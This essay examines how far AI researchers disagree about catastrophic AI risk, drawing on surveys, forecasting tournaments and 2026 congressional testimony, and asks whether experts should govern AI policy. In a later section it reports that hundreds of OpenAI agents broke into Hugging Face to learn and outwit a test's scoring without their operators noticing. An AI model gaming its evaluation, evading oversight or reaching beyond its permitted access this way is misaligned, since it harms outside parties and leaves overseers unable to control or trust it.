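# Expert disagreement about AI risk and the case for expert-led governance

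## What are technocracy and epistocracy, and where does expert disagreement enter?

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is, but governments still ask them for advice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree about the danger, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In September 2026 Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), he said lawmakers had maybe a year, and not much more, to set up safeguards, and he wanted development to slow down. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he was not worried "at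 all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview also covered a recent run of incidents with rogue AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Hinton called that a "little Chernobyl". LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes (the sealed environments in which companies test software) and said such incidents were totally preventable.

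A government that followed Hinton would slow the whole field, while one that accepted LeCun's diagnosis would at most press the companies to build better sandboxes.

In a technocracy, unelected specialists make public decisions, either formally or in effect. The word joins the Greek for skill and rule, and historians usually credit its modern meaning to the engineer William H. Smyth, who used it in 1919. No state is a pure technocracy, but partial forms are common. In many countries, central bank economists set interest rates without asking voters or parliament. An epistocracy distributes political power by knowledge, for example by giving well-informed citizens extra votes. Expert-led governance is a broader term for any arrangement that gives experts influence over policy, from a hearing in parliament to the final say. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to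 human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### Being believed and being obeyed

Much of the debate depends on the distinction between epistemic and political authority. Someone has epistemic authority on a subject when her saying something about it gives others reason to believe it. Someone has political authority when her decisions bind others. An engineer who reports that a bridge will fail has epistemic authority about the bridge, but she cannot close the road. The city council can, and its order binds drivers even if no councillor understands engineering.

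With AI, the difference between the two appears as soon as someone asks how much risk is too much. In October 2026 the New York City Council asked AI companies to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, did not know the number. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that she also thought it made no difference whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. John Kennedy, the only Republican senator at Hinton's briefing, thought Congress would have to take the danger seriously even at 1%, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Politico that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of the technology's benefits.

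These remarks are views about how much danger people should bear and for what return, not estimates. A computer scientist who could calculate the exact probability of disaster would still not have answered that question. Defenders of technocracy often reply that elected politicians can choose the goals and specialists can find the best means. This division of labour works reasonably well for a central bank with an inflation target, but in AI policy the politicians would first have to agree on the target.

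### Four grades of expert power

Experts' power over a policy can be divided into four levels: advising, setting technical standards, certifying or auditing, and deciding. An objection to letting experts decide may not apply to letting them advise.

Advising gives experts the least power. On 30 September 2026, two specialists testified before a US Senate subcommittee about AI agents that escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that AI companies automate their whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%, and said he wants the government to step in. He said recent estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that a cut to 10%, for example,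 would slow their race considerably. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, made a milder request. He asked government and companies to tell the public more about what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and what has gone wrong. The hearing closed without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The senators were free to take all of this advice or none of it. Advisers still have some power because they shape which options a politician knows about, and whoever picks the witnesses has some power too.

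Experts have more power when they set technical standards. A legislature can require AI systems to be safe, but somebody has to decide which tests a system must take and how many failures are too many, and those details may matter more than the wording of the law. Expert-set standards for AI are so far mostly a proposal. Dugan reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and other developers have called for a US-led global body to set safety standards, and that the US government has dismissed the idea. By December 2026 federal safety standards were among the leading proposals in Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Politicians could always overrule a standard they dislike, but those who cannot follow the technical reasons for it have little basis for deciding whether to do so.

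Auditors and certifiers apply a standard to a particular company or system and report whether it passes. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors are to assess safety. The Associated Press reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy and research group, wants the law to require audits of every company that builds the most advanced models. An auditor's power depends on what she may inspect and what happens when she reports a failure. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but Kokotajlo complained to the senators that OpenAI gave it six days on the premises and let it examine only one of several incidents. An auditor in that position can embarrass a company, but to keep a model off the market she would need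 the power to refuse approval. Auditing also requires narrower knowledge than forecasting extinction, so Hinton and LeCun could both accept a finding that a sandbox leaks.

Deciding is the strongest grade, and AI policy has no clear example of it yet. The nearest is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer of 2026. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down certain systems. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* describes a graduated scheme in which the government matches its response to the severity of an incident. This gives the power to the government, but not specifically to experts. Experts would be deciding if Congress let an independent agency of specialists judge the severity and order the shutdown, as a central bank sets interest rates.

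A body of specialists that can order a shutdown is clearly technocratic, at least for that decision. Advice alone is not, since the politician still chooses. Standards and audits fall in between, and are technocratic to the extent that nobody else can in practice reopen the specialists' decisions.

### Brennan's epistocracy is about voters

The American political philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known defender of epistocracy today. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he sorts citizens into hobbits, who care little and know little about politics; hooligans, who follow politics as fans follow a team; and vulcans, who weigh evidence without taking sides. He thinks most people are hobbits, hooligans or something in between, and that by voting they impose bad government on everyone else.

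Two critics, Eric Schliesser and Tom van der Meer, attacked epistocracy as "the rule of experts". Brennan replied in *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of* that the label does not fit, because he has no wish to make the Harvard economics department a ruling oligarchy. He agrees with his critics that practically everyone is too ignorant to run a government. His proposals instead change the electorate. A state might let only the best-informed 30% of voters vote, or give them extra votes. His favourite scheme, which he calls "government by simulated oracle", lets everyone vote, weights each vote by the knowledge the voter has demonstrated, and corrects for demographic influences.

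The correction exists because political knowledge is unevenly spread across a population. Suppose an invented electorate is half rich and half poor, and 60% of the rich and 20% of the poor pass a test of political knowledge. Each person who passes gets three votes and everyone else gets one. The rich then cast 2.2 votes each on average and the poor 1.4, so the rich hold about 61% of the votes. A simple correction would scale each group's votes back to half of the total, so that knowledge changes a voter's weight only relative to others in the same group. Informed poor voters would still outweigh uninformed poor voters, but the rich as a class would gain no extra voting power.

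Brennan's reasons also differ from a technocrat's. He reads Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing the predictions of political experts, as showing that experts predict badly on questions they themselves consider hard but well on easy ones. He argues that ordinary voters get the easy ones wrong, and his example is the British vote to leave the European Union. By his account, those who voted to leave were badly mistaken about how many immigrants lived in the country and what Britain paid to the EU.

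So a critique of technocracy does not automatically apply to epistocracy. Whether AI could end human life is among the hardest questions, and prizewinning scientists' disagreement about it is a reason to hesitate before letting a panel of scientists settle AI policy, but not a reason to doubt that some voters know more than others about immigration figures. Brennan's scheme also offers limited help with AI, because a better-informed electorate would still have to choose between Hinton and LeCun while the experts disagreed as much as before. Nor do critiques of epistocracy automatically apply to technocracy. Someone who thinks that all citizens are owed an equal vote can object to Brennan's scheme on that ground, but the objection does not apply to an AI auditor, who takes away nobody's vote.

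### The case for expert-led governance, step by step

The argument for giving experts power over AI policy runs through four premises.

1. Some people know more than others about advanced AI and its dangers.
2. The public, or the government acting for it, can identify those people.
3. Policy decisions come out better when those people's knowledge guides them.
4. Better decisions justify giving those people power over policy.

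Therefore, those people should have power over AI policy.

The more power the conclusion gives experts, the stronger the premises it needs. Almost anyone will grant enough of premise 4 to let experts testify at a hearing, but a defender needs much more to let them shut down a company's product or forbid a line of research. Premise 3 also involves a comparison, so the defender has to say whose decisions the experts would improve on, perhaps those of the present Congress or those of a legislature that takes expert advice and then decides for itself.

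Critics often object that the experts disagree, but this could be any of four objections, depending on which premise they mean to deny.

The objection to premise 1 is that nobody has the relevant knowledge. Hinton and LeCun know far more than a senator about how neural networks learn, but that does not mean either knows more about whether such networks will escape human control, since there is no track record to learn from. If people with the same training and evidence reach opposite conclusions, perhaps the training does not bear on the question. The strength of this objection depends on how much the specialists disagree, and on whether they disagree about everything or only about the remote and extreme outcomes.

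A more modest critic accepts that some of the experts are right but attacks premise 2 by denying that outsiders can tell which ones. A lawmaker who cannot judge the arguments has to rely on outward signs of credibility, and in this dispute the signs conflict. Hinton and LeCun share the Turing Award. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but a prize for past research is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control. Motives do not help much either. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push, by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about the dangers of AI. But LeCun has a new AI company, AMI Labs, while Hinton, according to SBS, gave up a senior post at Google in 2023 to speak freely. It is also unclear which field to consult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April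 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as something like a separate species. If they are right, people who study how societies absorb new technologies may know more about AI risk than people who build the models. Kokotajlo's testimony instead suggests consulting those who study how AI agents behave when no one is watching.

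The objection to premise 3 is that even if experts have the relevant knowledge, their disagreement leaves a government without clear guidance. The same law cannot follow both Hinton's advice and LeCun's, so its content depends on whom the government happens to consult. Experts who share a concern can also recommend different policies. Kokotajlo and Painter appeared before the same subcommittee on the same day, both worried about agents that no human can supervise closely, but one asked for a cut in the computing power that goes to AI research and the other asked for disclosure. The philosopher Julian Reiss has developed an argument that disagreement undermines experts' claim to be believed, which bears on premise 3 as well as premise 1. The objection succeeds only if experts disagree about the policies, since experts who differ wildly over the odds of extinction might still recommend the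 same audit.

Premise 4 can be challenged even if the experts are knowledgeable, easy to find and useful. Suppose two experts accept the same probability of disaster, but one would ban a model that the other would release because they place different values on the medical advances or economic growth it might bring. They disagree about which risks are worth taking, and neither has a better claim to decide that than the people who would bear the risk. The philosopher David Estlund goes further and denies that knowing better is enough to give someone the right to rule. If he is right, even complete agreement among AI experts would not establish premise 4.

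## How far apart are experts on the size of AI risk, and why?

Prominent researchers disagree almost completely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Famous researchers are a poor guide to what their profession thinks, because journalists seek out people with striking views. Large surveys are a better guide, although their results depend a good deal on whom the pollsters ask and how they word the question.

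### Researchers' estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the third survey, in autumn 2023, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking them for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, which differed in the cause or period they named.

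| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study of how 241 AI models answered the same question, reports that the researchers' answers about AI advances with no time limit ranged from 0% to 100%.

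The table also shows a median of 10% for loss of control, twice the median for AI advances of any kind. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways put together. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Naming a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine. In surveys like these, a difference between 5% and 10% may reflect little more than the wording.

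AI Impacts also asked all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many researchers are deeply unsure themselves, so the profession does not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

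The fourth round of the AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the question about AI advances with no time limit, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is probably the better measure of how far opinion moved, because people like round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the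 conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names.

### Forecasters, and a question without numbers

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts with superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster put these at 2.13% and 0.38%. Although participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, neither group persuaded the other of much. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear weapons and biological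 risks, but the difference was much smaller. Some of the gap on AI may therefore come from a general difference between people who study a danger and generalist forecasters.

FRI now also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late spring 2026 it asked them about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg called FRI's polls the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg's own answer was that it probably won't, but that the odds remain worryingly high, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of the article (*Bloomberg*). The panel's experts disagree about the technology as well as its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize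 Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict all of this. The UCL team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand, as she describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam concludes that researchers' worries are far more immediate and social than the headlines about extinction suggest.

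Karanam's figures are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on human extinction and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. When AI Impacts asked its own respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved, false information also came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". Karanam counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk, though some of the people in these groups may have had similar dangers in mind. Even if all of them did, the total would be only about 10%. The typical AI researcher does not seem to worry much about extinction, even if she gives it a disturbing probability when surveyed.

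### Objections to the surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey but later regretted it because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

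The assumption that Dietterich disliked does not seem to have raised the estimates. It applied to the question about the overall effects of high-level machine intelligence, where the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 9%. The means were higher, between 14% and 19%, for the three questions about extinction and disempowerment, which did not include it.

Dietterich has a stronger case when he says that most respondents do not analyze the risk carefully. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She replies that any AI policy depends on somebody's guess about the future. She also thinks the forecasts are useful because many people had assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried.

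An experiment on college graduates by Karger and colleagues at FRI showed how much such guesses can vary. Some of the graduates saw the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers react similarly, a median of 5% might mean almost nothing. Grace doubts that they do. She argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and many of her respondents wrote 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest, which would be odd if further reflection greatly lowered the estimates. Her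 reply is fairly convincing against a millionfold error, but it doesn't explain the smaller inconsistencies in her own results.

Non-response is harder to deal with. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not answer, and about 90% in 2024. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to make themselves heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of self-selection. The audience of an event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question AI Impacts had asked, although the slight change in wording and the gap of more than two years may also have affected the result.

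Grace answers that her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about these effects gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole group.

That makes it unlikely that committed worriers created the 5%, but it doesn't show how many sceptics, like Dietterich, know the debate well and stay away because they reject its terms. Grace has little evidence about them. Only 12 people used a link in 2024 to explain why they had declined, and two of these wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. The true median could therefore be below 5% if sceptics are missing, but experts would still disagree, because the answers already cover the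 whole range.

### An eight-week attempt to resolve the disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration to find out why the estimates differ so much. In this method, opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

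All participants first estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

The two groups spent the next eight weeks working on the disagreement. FRI asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them also questioned specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. They argued on an online forum between calls.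 The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Together with FRI, the participants produced about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that could be settled by 2030 and might change somebody's estimate. They made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on another four.

By the end, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. The two groups' estimates still did not overlap, as the most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

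Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as that side did. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for extinction risk rests on theory. The concerned group argued that nobody knows how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem), that progress is fast and that competition makes companies careless.

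The groups' different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often debate, were weak cruxes.

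Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can't think she has more than a 10% chance of raising that to 1%, because her average would then already exceed 0.1%. Even an open-minded sceptic must therefore expect most news to change her estimate very little. The groups would also have learned most from different kinds of news, the concerned participants from results in alignment research and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems that demonstrably seek power in harmful ways.

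The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. FRI asked how likely AI was to cause bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups also thought AI would very likely surpass human thinking in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100 (88% and 90%). But when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

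The disagreement was therefore largely about speed, and also about severity, though less than one might think. When FRI asked about more than 60% of humanity dying before 2100, which does not require AI to kill every last survivor, the medians were still 32% and 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations about how soon AI will far exceed humans in every field, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond.

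The researchers found that these expectations rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent AI to be similarly bad for humans. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

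FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups' final medians, a factor of about 170, does not measure how far apart experts usually are. Nine of the 11 sceptics were not AI specialists. The study is better evidence that informed, patient people can understand each other and still disagree widely.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

The sceptics outside FRI's study may know less about the arguments. Severin Field tested this by emailing a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, 111 of whom responded. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5 and to say how well they knew several technical terms.

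The beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tend to believe that future AI systems will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want more caution. These clusters are correlations, and many respondents held a mix of views. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought these risks were overstated.

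People in the tool cluster knew less about AI safety. One of Field's test terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. In his table, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but the table contradicts this. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts, and Field suggests that better communication of AI safety should start by explaining them.

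This correlation does not show that the concerned are right. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. People who find the first few arguments weak have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that is not evidence for astrology. Judging who is right by familiarity with concepts could also favour the sceptics, because Field found the most concerned participants slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts.

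FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and still ended at 0.12%, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of the disagreement. AI Impacts also found only a modest difference between researchers who had thought hard about the subject and those who had not. Field's results call for further caution because his sample of safety researchers was very small and came mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study. He puts them at 9% of respondents, or about ten people, and the averages he reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven answered those questions.

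### Sorting the causes

The causes of the disagreement fall under five headings: facts, definitions, reasoning about cases without precedent, values and incentives.

Studies differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. Grace says she does not know how much of her respondents' probability refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a far lower bar, which counted, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if current practice continued. This 10% is not directly comparable to the 10% from AI Impacts, which refers to human extinction or disempowerment and not to a large financial loss. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since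 FRI gave both of its groups the same one and they still disagreed.

Research could in principle answer some of the factual questions. Field's safety researchers mostly agreed that existing methods could produce AI that does science better than the best human scientists (an average of 3.57 out of 5), while his academics mostly disagreed (2.40). Progress over the next few years should help show who is right. However, FRI's participants expected that answers to even their best short-term questions would close only a small part of the gap.

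Most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from how people reason about something that has never happened. A forecaster normally looks for similar cases and counts how often they ended badly, but with AI the choice of similar cases largely determines the result. Electricity and the internet are reassuring comparisons, the arrival of humans among other large mammals is a terrible one, and no experiment can show which group AI belongs to. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion about a slightly different dispute, whether human-level AI will transform society at all. They argue that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about history and technological change, including whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating. Two computer scientists could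 accept every published result about today's models and still make different forecasts.

Values have more influence on what people do with an estimate than on the estimate itself. One of FRI's sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Values can still affect how much evidence someone demands before raising the alarm. Van Erven thinks talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems, so he has a reason to demand more evidence, while someone who fears extinction above all has a reason to accept less. Temperament may matter as well. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

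Each side accuses the other of bad incentives. The investor Marc Andreessen has suggested that some company heads warn of disaster because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Critics of AI Impacts note that it has received money from backers of effective altruism. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey is used to pay respondents $50 each, which makes the sample less biased. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

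Money is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since FRI paid both groups by the hour and most of the superforecasters had no obvious stake in whether AI is dangerous. Social influence is harder to rule out. For each group, one very informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than just follow the crowd, but they could not separate the two explanations.

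### Have the incidents of 2026 changed experts' estimates?

FRI's sceptics had wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came close to that. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and to outwit it. Insider.gr reports that the OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know what was going on.

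People in both of Field's clusters can fit the attack into what they already believed. Those who hold the agent view can see it as instrumental convergence, since the agents broke into another company to pursue a harmless goal, a good score. LeCun, who blames leaky sandboxes, can answer that badly contained software does unexpected things. An event favors one view only if that view made it more likely than the other did. The attack counts somewhat against the tool view, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, and people can only turn off a system if they know it is misbehaving. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because it reveals little about whether AI could kill everyone or whether society would respond in time. It does not quite match the METR crux, which also required an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

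Several well-known researchers gave alarming estimates in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction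 warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Christiano's wording suggests that he has changed his mind, but LeCun has not changed his, and a handful of statements cannot show that experts in general have. Reporters and campaigners looked for worried insiders, and Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. For most of these estimates, there is also no earlier answer from the same person to the same question.

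The large surveys were conducted too early to show how the summer's events affected experts' views. Newspapers reported in September that AI Impacts' median had doubled, but the researchers it surveyed had answered 19 months before the attack, so the increase wasn't a reaction to the summer's events. FRI also asked its panel about mass deaths before those events, in late spring.

Only one survey of AI researchers seems to have taken place since July, and it was small. Cybernews, a news outlet, questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be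 very good or fairly good. The report mentions no earlier round for comparison, and "very plausible" doesn't correspond to a definite probability that could be compared with AI Impacts' medians. No one has yet measured whether the attack changed expert opinion. To do so, AI Impacts or FRI would have to ask a comparable group one of its old questions again.

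## Do experts agree on what governments should do?

In late 2026, many experts agree on modest measures such as safety tests and incident reports. They disagree about whether anyone should have the power to stop a company from building or releasing a model, and about who should have it. If experts all recommended the same laws, a government could act without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

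### Four positions

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, wants the strictest policy. He would ban the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses the abilities of the whole human species, until there is strong public support for it and a consensus that developers can build it safely. He defended the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium in a debate that Liron Shapira hosted. Tegmark co-founded the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology.

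The main reason for a ban is that people might not foresee a disaster or get a second chance after it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the news agency AFP that chimpanzees probably could not list all the ways humans might wipe them out. But Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* also reports him saying that current systems do not pose this danger and that human misuse is a higher risk over the next year or two. His argument therefore supports limits on what companies build next more than limits on what they already sell.

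Under Tegmark's condition, the ban would stay in force for as long as experts disagree, whereas critics of regulation usually treat disagreement as a reason to wait before passing a law. The ban could last a long time, given how little FRI's sceptics and worriers changed their views in eight weeks of argument. The cut in research computing that Kokotajlo proposed to the Senate would slow development without requiring a consensus before it could resume.

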